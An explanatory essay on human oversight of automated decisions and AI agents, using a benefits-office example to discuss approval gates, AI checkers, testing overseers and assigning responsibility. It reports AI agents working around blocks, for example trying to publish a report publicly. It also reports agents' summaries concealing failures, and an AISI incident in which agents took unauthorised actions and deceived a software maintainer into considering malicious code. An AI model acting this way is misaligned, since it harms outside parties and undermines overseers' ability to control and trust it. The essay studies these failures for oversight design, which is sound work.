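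Approving every step gives her the most control in theory. It suits a task of ten actions, but in a task of 1,000 she would probably have stopped reading long before the email that matters. Approving the plan first is a better use of her time, and users seem to read plans. She might see at once that the plan includes emailing employers and tell the agent to write to the payroll company instead. She would still need to check whether the agent kept to the plan.

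A second option is to require the officer's approval only for actions she cannot undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the officer would review eight of every 1,000 actions, which would take 40 minutes at five minutes each. But about half of that sample was software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the rate may be higher in other jobs. An agent that writes to 60 employers, for example, takes 60 irreversible actions in one part of the job.

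The gate also depends on correctly sorting actions into reversible and irreversible ones. Changing a wage record may be wrongly classed as reversible because the office can change it back. If the new figure triggers a suspension that night, the claimant's rent will be late even if the office restores the old figure in the morning.

Limits set in advance need no attention while the agent works. The office could bar the agent from stopping any payment or contacting anyone outside the office. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses it. The officer might let the agent correct wage records, thinking only of this month's, and find that it has also changed last year's.

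Agents also tend to try another way when they are blocked. Anthropic reports that when one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public site. Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden result, the problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses. The agent may be allowed to read claimants' names, make a list and send lists to the payroll company, but if it does all three, the company learns who is on benefits. Limits on each action would not prevent this, so the office also needs limits on where information may go.

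Finally, the officer could review the work afterwards. She would see the whole result and could compare many tasks. Gaube and colleagues call it *systemic* oversight when people use such comparisons to improve the system. Reviewing afterwards is enough for a draft report but too late for a payment or an email. She should check the log of actions as well as the agent's summary, because Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

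These choices work best together. For the faulty wage records, the officer could approve the plan, bar the agent from stopping payments, read each outgoing message and check a sample of the corrected records the next day.

### Letting another AI system read first

The remaining option is to have a second AI system read the actions and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Claude Code now works roughly like this by default on several plans. A checker allows or blocks each potentially harmful action. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

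But if the officer can't follow the agent, she needs a reason to trust the system that checks it. The most direct would be a good record on the same kind of task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

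These figures imply a hit rate of about 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a ratio of just over 200. Under the rule for overrides, it prevents more errors than it creates if more than about one action in 200 is dangerous. It would be worth using even if dangerous actions were much rarer, because an agent that is wrongly blocked usually only has to try again, while a dangerous action that gets through might delete a database.

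A second reason would be that the checker makes different mistakes from the agent. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. This makes it more independent, but both systems are Anthropic models and may share weaknesses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A vague instruction could mislead both systems. If the officer wrote "tidy up the old wage records", the agent might delete them, and the checker might treat her words as permission.

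One might hope that a human would catch whatever the checker missed. Anthropic also ran the checker on the dangerous commands from its experiment, and its totals imply the following results:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The checker blocked 89% of the commands, far more than the testers refused. The testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 (5%) it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of commands, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. Having a human approve commands is therefore a poor reason to rely on the checker if that human is a tired user clicking through requests.

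Adding a third system to check the second would only raise the same question. At some point the office needs evidence from outside these systems, such as what happened to claimants, or actions that a rested person has examined carefully. Suppose ten of the agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous and the checker blocks eight. If the officer reads a random 100 of the actions it allowed, which takes 50 minutes, she has about a one-in-five chance of finding either of the two it missed. This would do little to protect the claimants in that task. But over 50 such tasks, her samples would include about ten of the checker's misses. If she recognises them, that is enough to show her what kind of dangerous action it lets through.

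Outside testing can also help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the checker with invented cases, and the checker's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic says the checker does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The benefits office could reasonably let such a system check the agent's file searches, but a person should still review anything that stops a payment.

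### A contribution that a human refused

An incident in July 2026 shows what a careful person can do, and how risky it is to depend on one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, including whether they could help attackers. It had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how agents in ten of these runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

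In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainer had advantages that the user of an agent often lacks. The code could not enter the project without approval, so doing nothing was safe. The maintainer had not given the agent its task and gained nothing if it succeeded. A member of the public was also careful, opening the suspicious code only in an isolated environment.

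There were few other safeguards. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not set up live monitoring of the runs. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff then stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance" rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

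The maintainer was also not AISI's overseer, as AISI had not asked this person to watch its agents. The maintainer was doing their job properly for the software project, and AISI was lucky that they refused the code. A busier maintainer might have accepted it, and one refusal does not show how often other maintainers would refuse.

AISI says the public cannot use the models in this configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents treated the exercise as fictional, and it has found no resulting real-world harm. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. It is better evidence about oversight, because an institute with expert staff learned of the problem days late.

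AISI now intends to justify each decision to grant internet access, to monitor runs live with the power to block actions, and to limit in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its task. The benefits office could apply the same lesson by holding every message to an outsider until the officer has read it. Otherwise, nobody would be in a position to notice a bad email before the employer received it.

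## Testing whether the oversight works

Holding back an agent's message or suspension until the officer has reviewed it protects claimants only if she would notice a bad one. The office probably has plenty of figures about her work, but most of them could look the same whether she does it well or badly.

### Override rates and signatures

The easiest figure to collect is the share of decisions that the officer overrides. It depends on the software's error rate *e*, her hit rate *h* and her false-alarm rate *f*:

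override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

One number can't reveal three unknowns. Suppose two officers each review 200 flags, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 20 of them:

| | Wrong flags overridden | Right flags overridden | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 16 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 80% | 2% |
| Second officer | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 10% | 10% |

Two officers can both have an override rate of 10%, even if one of them does no better than she would by cancelling every tenth suspension without reading the file. An officer who overrides almost nothing may have excellent software or may have stopped checking its decisions. One who overrides a third of the flags she reviews may be carefully correcting bad software, or sparing the claimants she likes.

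A signature is even weaker evidence of oversight. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes employers that use software to score job applicants. It found that most of them thought their managers made the decisions. In its case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked to make each one. He may have considered the green candidates carefully, so showing that he reviews some files does not establish that he reviews them all.

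### Comparing the human, the machine and both

A test has to start with the harm that oversight should reduce. In the benefits office, this might be the number of weeks people wrongly go without rent money, with overpayments given less weight. A working group at Schloss Dagstuhl listed many other things to measure, such as overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, and how long an intervention takes. These can help explain why oversight fails, but an officer can be knowledgeable, motivated and quick and still leave claimants no safer. Before it sees any results, the office should also decide how much improvement would be enough. Otherwise, it will be tempted to call whatever it finds sufficient.

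It then needs to compare the software alone, the officer alone and the two together. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in the courts and separated three questions that are easy to confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether it changes what judges decide. A supplier who proves that its software is accurate has answered only the first question. On the third, they found that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

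The comparison is fairly simple with old files. Experienced staff investigate 300 of them thoroughly to establish the right answers. The office runs the software on all 300, and its officers decide a random half with the software's flags and the other half without. The officers should work under their usual quota and interruptions, because a test in a quiet room would not reflect the conditions in which they decide real claims.

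Live decisions are harder to test because the decision often prevents us from seeing whether it was right, as with the detained defendants in the study by Angelova and colleagues. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) offer another way to deal with this *selective labels problem*. They randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the machine's recommendation, and defendants don't know which cases these are.

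To see why this works, suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a recommendation and 1,000 with one. In each group, some unknown number *N* of defendants would behave well if released without bail. Because the cases were assigned at random, *N* should be about the same in both groups.

- Without recommendations, the judge releases 700 people without bail, of whom 600 behave well and 100 do not. She has therefore demanded bail needlessly from *N* − 600 people. Her errors total 100 + *N* − 600, or *N* − 500.
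- With recommendations, she releases 650 people, of whom 570 behave well and 80 do not. Her errors total 80 + *N* − 570, or *N* − 490.

The recommendations led to about ten more errors, whatever *N* is. This method measures the difference in errors between the two arrangements, but not how many errors occur under either one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed an experiment on about 1,900 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a tool's recommendations in some cases but not others. Her decisions differed from the recommendations in just over 30% of cases. Seeing them made her agree with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change her error rate. The tool never decided cases alone in the experiment, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it would have been significantly worse than the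 judge on missed court dates and new violent crimes, and it tended to recommend bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that an algorithm did better than most judges who overrode it. But they compared the judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County comparison also reflected how severe the tool was. The algorithms, courts and defendants also differed. An office therefore can't assume another office's result will hold for its own software and staff.

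### How many cases a test needs

To find *h*, the office counts how many wrong decisions the officer overrides. Only wrong decisions count towards this, so a test of several hundred files may say very little about it. For a margin of error *d* at 95% confidence, the number of wrong decisions needed is about:

n = 1.96² × h(1 − h)/d²

The result is largest when *h* is 50%, so 50% is the safe assumption before the test. To estimate *h* to within 10 percentage points, the office needs 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96 wrong decisions.

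If 20 of the week's 80 flags are wrong, the officer will see 96 wrong ones in about five weeks. If only 2% are wrong, she would have to review about 4,800 flags, which would take 60 weeks. Oversight is therefore hardest to test when the software is good. The office can speed up the test by planting errors. If these make up 10% of the flags she reviews, she needs to review only about 960, which would take 12 weeks.

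The other 864 files would give a more precise estimate of *f*. If the software's decisions in those files are all correct and the officer overrides 5% of them, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. This still may not settle whether she helps. With a measured hit rate of 60%, her ratio of *h* to *f* is 12, above the nine she needs if the software is wrong 10% of the time. But if the true values are 50% for *h* and 6.5% for *f*, the ratio is below eight, which is not enough.

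The office must also use the software's real error rate when it interprets the results, because an officer who reduces errors when the software is wrong in 10% of cases, as in the test, can add to them when it is wrong in 2%. Her hit rate may differ between the test and live work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, false alarms also fall when targets are rare, because people become less willing to report a target. A test with many planted errors may therefore overstate both *h* and *f* in live work. The office could check this by planting fewer errors over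 a longer period and seeing whether the results change.

An overall hit rate of 60% could be the average of 80% for people with steady wages and 40% for people with irregular hours. Estimating each rate to within 10 points takes 96 wrong decisions per group, so testing both takes 192.

Test results go out of date when the supplier updates the software, new officers start, or the workload changes. The office should repeat the test after any such change, and could also permanently plant four files a week, or 96 in 24 weeks. The ICO expects employers to check recruitment software for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

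### Planting errors in live work

Officers may take more care than usual if they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary work than on announced tests. It describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began to plant its own test cases. A quality team, separate from the laboratory sections, invented suspects and submitted evidence such as blood with a known alcohol concentration. Between 2015 and 2018 the team submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

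The Houston team tried to keep its mock evidence out of real investigations. Staff volunteered their fingerprints, which the team registered under false names in a local database. It limited the fingerprint tests to property and other non-violent crimes because the laboratory searches prints from those crimes only locally. For DNA, the team used an internal list of staff and purchased profiles to keep the test profiles out of the national database.

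The benefits office would need similar precautions. It should invent claimants rather than alter a real person's file, because if the officer missed the error and a later safeguard failed, someone who never agreed to take part would lose their rent money. It should also keep the invented claims out of its fraud statistics and the data the supplier uses to retrain the software.

Even then, planting files burdens people who did not choose it. The officer would spend 48 hours on 96 invented files while real claimants waited, so the office should reduce her normal caseload to match. She may also resent the deception. Besides telling her in advance that some files are tests, the office can promise to use the first results to improve her working conditions rather than to discipline her. This promise is fair, and it also protects the test, because an officer who fears punishment for missing a planted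 error may start cancelling suspensions just to be safe.

The size of the planted errors affects how many of them reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was two points out, and 55% when it was four points out. An office that planted only glaring errors would therefore overestimate how often its reviewers catch errors in general.

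The office should record what finally happened to the payment as well as whether the officer noticed a problem. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, describes an experiment in which an explanation helped more people recognise that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. The officer's reason matters too, because a suspicious officer will catch some errors by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, counts a *right-reason hit* only if the overseer names the criterion that the wrong decision violated. If the officer cancels a suspension because the claimant "sounded honest" and never notices that the wages belong to another man, her decision is a hit but not a right-reason hit.

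Planting test cases works better as a measurement than as a remedy for inattention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, though they also raised false alarms.

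### Cases without a right answer

Nobody can test the officer's decisions about mercy by planting errors, because there is no agreed answer to compare hers with. The office can still find out something about how well she judges.

If the office holds monthly practice sessions on old files, the same group could act as a panel and decide some of the officer's own files. If the panel's members agree with each other and the officer repeatedly decides differently, she should have to explain why. If the members disagree, her decision may be one of several reasonable ones.

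Raw agreement can overstate how consistent reviewers are, because they would agree on some cases by chance. Suppose two reviewers each confirm 80% of 100 suspensions and agree on 85. By chance they would agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure that *Beyond Accuracy* uses to compare judges of overseers' reasons, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

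The panel can also assess her reasons without knowing what she decided. A good reason cites a fact about the claimant, connects it with the purpose of the rule, and would apply to others. To test consistency, the office could give officers invented files that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the claimant's name or whether he was rude on the telephone. An officer who excuses the polite man but not the rude one has treated like cases differently, even if nobody can say whether either deserved mercy. Consistency is not enough, though, because an officer who refuses everyone would also pass this test.

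Successful appeals are useful evidence, but mainly about the people who appeal. If six of 60 suspended claimants appeal and three win, the office knows little about the other 54, who may include the most frightened claimants. The office could mix a random sample of those 54 files in with the real appeals it sends to the appeals officer. None of these methods removes a prejudice shared by the officers, the panel and the appeals officer.

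For fairness between groups, the office can measure whether the officer improves matters only after the council has chosen which definition to use.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments as ways to test whether an organisation complies with oversight rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded which problems they detected and whether they overrode the right outputs.

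Checklists take little effort, but an office could tick every item and still give its officer only 12 minutes for each file. Adding an item about time would help, but one could keep adding items indefinitely. Experiments measure whether the oversight works, but they need people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations can always justify theirs afterwards as the best possible.

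Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would miss offices where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. It seems better to use the checklist to reject arrangements that cannot work, such as a screen that doesn't show the payroll records, and to require an experiment wherever an undetected error could make someone lose their home. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, already does some of this. It asks organisations to write a test plan with a sample size and an acceptable error rate, log each override with its reasons, and be able to re-review decisions if one reviewer goes wrong. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading information.

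### Writing the arrangement down

An auditor can test an arrangement only if somebody has described it. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this, which the benefits office might fill in as follows:

| Part | What to describe | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Task layer | The task, the AI system, its users and their organisation | Software flags 80 of 1,000 claims a week; it confuses people with the same name |
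| Oversight layer | The aim of oversight, supporting tools, overseers and their organisation | The officer can cancel any suspension, sees the payroll records and has half an hour per file |
| Oversight process | How overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene | She checks dates of birth, cancels mismatches and reports repeated faults to the supplier |

The office would complete the second and third parts separately for overseers who check single cases, those who look for patterns across many cases, and those who enforce legal duties. It can leave out whatever does not apply.

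Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, a system transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for non-native English speakers, and can lower their scores. A hiring manager watches for bad transcripts, a technician compares groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether any differences are unfair. Filling in the template showed that two of these overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle.

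This is a benefit, because a vague policy would have hidden the gap. But the people who filled in the examples had helped write the paper, and a completed template does not show that anyone catches errors. The template has a place for measurable outcomes, such as reduced error rates, but the hiring example leaves them out of the oversight task. It also has overseers intervene at their discretion, without a threshold that an auditor could check. The benefits office should add *h*, *f* and the date of the last test.

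### Proof before use, and what it costs

Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm. Walter, an economist writing while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, proposed a similar requirement for every high-risk use. At a minimum, the test would compare results with and without human oversight. If oversight failed the test, nobody should rely on it. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials, and for a ban on using a system in its current form if oversight could not prevent its biases. Article 14 as adopted contains no such test.

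A difficulty with these proposals is that they place the tests in the assessment done before a system is sold. At that point, a supplier can test whether its screen helps people notice errors, but it can't know what quota a benefits office will set two years later. The supplier should therefore prove that people can oversee its product, and the office should prove that its own staff do so.

The main objection is that testing takes a lot of work. A separate test on 960 old files would take officers 480 hours, plus the work of establishing the right answers. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department might give up on useful systems. A small employer may not see 96 wrong decisions in ten years.

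The office can avoid much of this extra work by planting errors in live work, because the officer would have reviewed the 864 real files anyway. That leaves her 48 hours on planted files, the time to invent them, and a second look at enough of the real files to estimate *f*. Offices with the same software could share invented files, though each would still have to test its own officers.

A smaller organisation can run a smaller test. With 24 planted errors, the margin of error on an overseer's hit rate is about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a good overseer from a fairly good one but narrow enough to identify a useless one. If an overseer catches only three of the 24, her true hit rate is unlikely to be above a third. An organisation that cannot run even this test may have other reasons to keep a human reviewer, such as giving people a hearing, but it should not tell them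 that the reviewer protects them from the machine's mistakes.

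## Deciding who answers for the outcome

A test can measure how many errors the office's officer misses, but not whether she is to blame for them. If she catches 75% of the 20 wrong flags each week, five wrong suspensions go through, or 250 in a working year of 50 weeks. The families who lose their rent money will want to know who is responsible. She may have been careless in some of these cases, but a careful person would also miss a few, so the total doesn't show that she did anything wrong.

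### Control and knowledge

People can usually be blamed fairly for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, treats a person as responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on them. It seems right to add that a person is also responsible if he should have known those facts, since otherwise anyone could avoid blame by not looking.

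Suppose the software again matches a claimant to the wages of another man with the same name, and the claimant's rent money stops. How much the officer is to blame depends on what she could have known and done.

In one version, she could have caught the mistake and stopped the suspension. The payroll record, which she can open on her screen, shows the wrong date of birth. She has half an hour to review the file, and the "cancel" button works. She confirms the suspension without opening the record because she wants to go home. She is to blame, even though the software made the first mistake.

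In another version of the case, she could not have known that the record was another man's. The payroll company has copied the claimant's date of birth onto it, so the details match. She checks the record, telephones the claimant twice, gets no answer and confirms. She helped to cause the suspension but is not to blame for it. She would be to blame if she had chosen to skip a training session where the office explained how to spot such records, because her ignorance would then be her own fault.

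In the last version, she notices the wrong date of birth but cannot act on it, because only her manager can approve a cancellation, he has gone home, and the payment instructions go to the bank at six. She is not to blame for the suspension, but she would be to blame if she said nothing the next morning, when the office could still make an emergency payment.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is also a morally responsible one. If they are right, an office that denies a well-meaning officer any of those three can neither rely on her as a safeguard nor rightly blame her. In practice, these conditions come in degrees. An officer with 12 minutes for each file can reasonably be blamed for missing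 a wrong date of birth on her screen, but not for failing to discover that a claimant was in hospital.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias worries about cases in which nobody meets the conditions. He argues that a manufacturer ordinarily transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour in a manual.

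One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had altered its program since delivery. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly held responsible for everything they do, and he calls this the *responsibility gap*. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If a weapon that chooses its own targets commits what would be a war crime, its programmers and commander may not have had enough control to be held responsible, and punishing the weapon would be pointless.

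Someone can be responsible for an error even if nobody could have predicted it. The benefits office cannot predict which suspensions will be wrong, but it can predict that about 20 of the week's 80 flags will be. If it lets those flags stop payments without a proper review, it has chosen to impose that risk on claimants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss the same reasoning as *tracing* in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

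Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, but he replies that there may have been no safe alternative and that giving up learning machines is unrealistic. This may be a good answer for a tower with 90 floors, but it is a poor one for the benefits office, because the office could continue payments until somebody has checked each flag.

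Blame is also only one kind of responsibility. Even if nobody is to blame, the office can owe a claimant an explanation, his missing money and a fix to the software. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole, because a sandstorm blocks his view and his signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. The benefits office could similarly compensate everyone it wrongly suspends without first looking for someone to blame.

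These objections narrow the gap but don't close it. Suppose a payroll company gives only a week's notice of a new file format, the supplier's update arrives a day late, and a manager forgets to forward an email. Each lapse is minor and would have been harmless alone, but together they leave 50 people without their rent money. No individual deserves blame in proportion to that harm.

Having a human expert verify every result and take responsibility for it can fill such a gap only if an expert is available and has enough time for each case. Matthias rejects this solution for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. The benefits office has an expert, but 2.4 minutes per claim would not give her the control she would need to be blamed fairly.

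### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take most of the blame despite having had little control. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and the backup pumps started. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close, and cooling water drained out. The backup water could not get through either, because a worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

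The operators now had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded. They had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also said the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that "human error" meant only their errors. Other people had designed a control room that hid the water level, told workers to test valves in a way that saved money, and kept the reactor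 running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe.

Elish considers this more than ordinary scapegoating because how people define a machine's proper functioning can decide in advance who will be at fault. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though research shows that people handle sudden handovers badly. If the plane then crashes, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. A benefits supplier could do the same by stating in its manual that the user must verify every match. Every wrong suspension would then count as the officer's mistake, even if her screen didn't show what she needed to verify the match.

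Sometimes the machine is blamed, as it was in the press after the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses. Elish points out that those accidents became public only after months of investigation had established a software fault, which the technicians had no way of seeing. This suggests that a benefits officer is most exposed to blame when one family's eviction suddenly makes the news, and less so when an audit gradually reveals wrong suspensions.

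An operator can be in a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had not adequately assessed the risks, supervised its drivers or guarded against their complacency. Elish adds that Uber's software disabled the safety features Volvo had built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time.

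BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that the driver received three years' supervised probation for endangerment, and that the court heard she had been streaming a television programme. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. It probably isn't, but she could have put her phone away. She is therefore partly to blame, though her fault doesn't reduce Uber's. A company that relies on people to stay alert through hours of monotony should expect some of them to look for entertainment.

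### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what must be true beforehand for humans to remain in control, rather than whom to blame after a failure. Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" of weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for it, which they adapt from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

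The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A program that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It actually detected snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

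The benefits software makes a similar mistake with the woman in hospital, because it responds to missed interviews and not to whether she cooperates. The arrangement can still satisfy the tracking condition, which applies to the people and the machine together, if the officer finds out that she is in hospital and cancels the suspension. It fails the condition if the officer has no time to telephone.

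The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be able to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where this understanding is divided. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

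This could easily happen in the benefits office. The supplier's engineers know the software matches wages by name alone, but they assume an officer checks each match. The officer knows she will answer for a wrong suspension, but she believes the software also compares dates of birth. Everyone is competent and well-meaning, yet the man with the common name loses his rent money. Telling the officer about the weakness would satisfy the tracing condition, but a policy making her "fully accountable" would not, because she already accepts that she is accountable.

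As worded, however, the condition requires understanding but not power. An officer who knows about the matching problem and expects claimants to blame her would satisfy it even if only her absent manager could cancel a suspension. Elsewhere in the paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. Under this better test, the person who answers for the outcome in the benefits office may be the manager who sets the quota and could hire a second officer, rather than anyone who reads files.

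The software that picks out people unlikely to appeal could pass both tests. It responds to the managers' wish to save money, and they know exactly how it does so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept results of this kind because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. They compare such cases to that of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Having control makes the commander more clearly guilty. One could reply that the public's reasons are the relevant ones, and that the software therefore fails the tracking test, but somebody would first have to decide on moral grounds whose reasons count.

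### When a decision aid narrows the choice

An AI system may also help the overseer by recommending interventions or blocking those it classifies as dangerous. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) identify a dilemma in *Don't blame me*: restricting an overseer's choices can prevent harm, but it also weakens the connection between her actions and the outcome, even though she may have been appointed so that a person would be responsible.

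In one experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available, or only four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always among those available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

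Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood it less well. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The number of actions also did not change how responsible participants thought the system's developer was.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the decision aid improved decisions significantly only when it left a single option. With two or four options, participants chose no better than with all six. They therefore question whether the law should require a human overseer where safety depends on leaving the overseer only one option.

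The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. In the final situation, participants could not have prevented the crash, whether they had six actions available or one. If they were thinking of that crash when they answered, they felt responsible because they appeared to have a choice. Some had probably also crashed the drone earlier through their own mistakes, which may have influenced their answers. The participants were not professional overseers, and nobody could get hurt.

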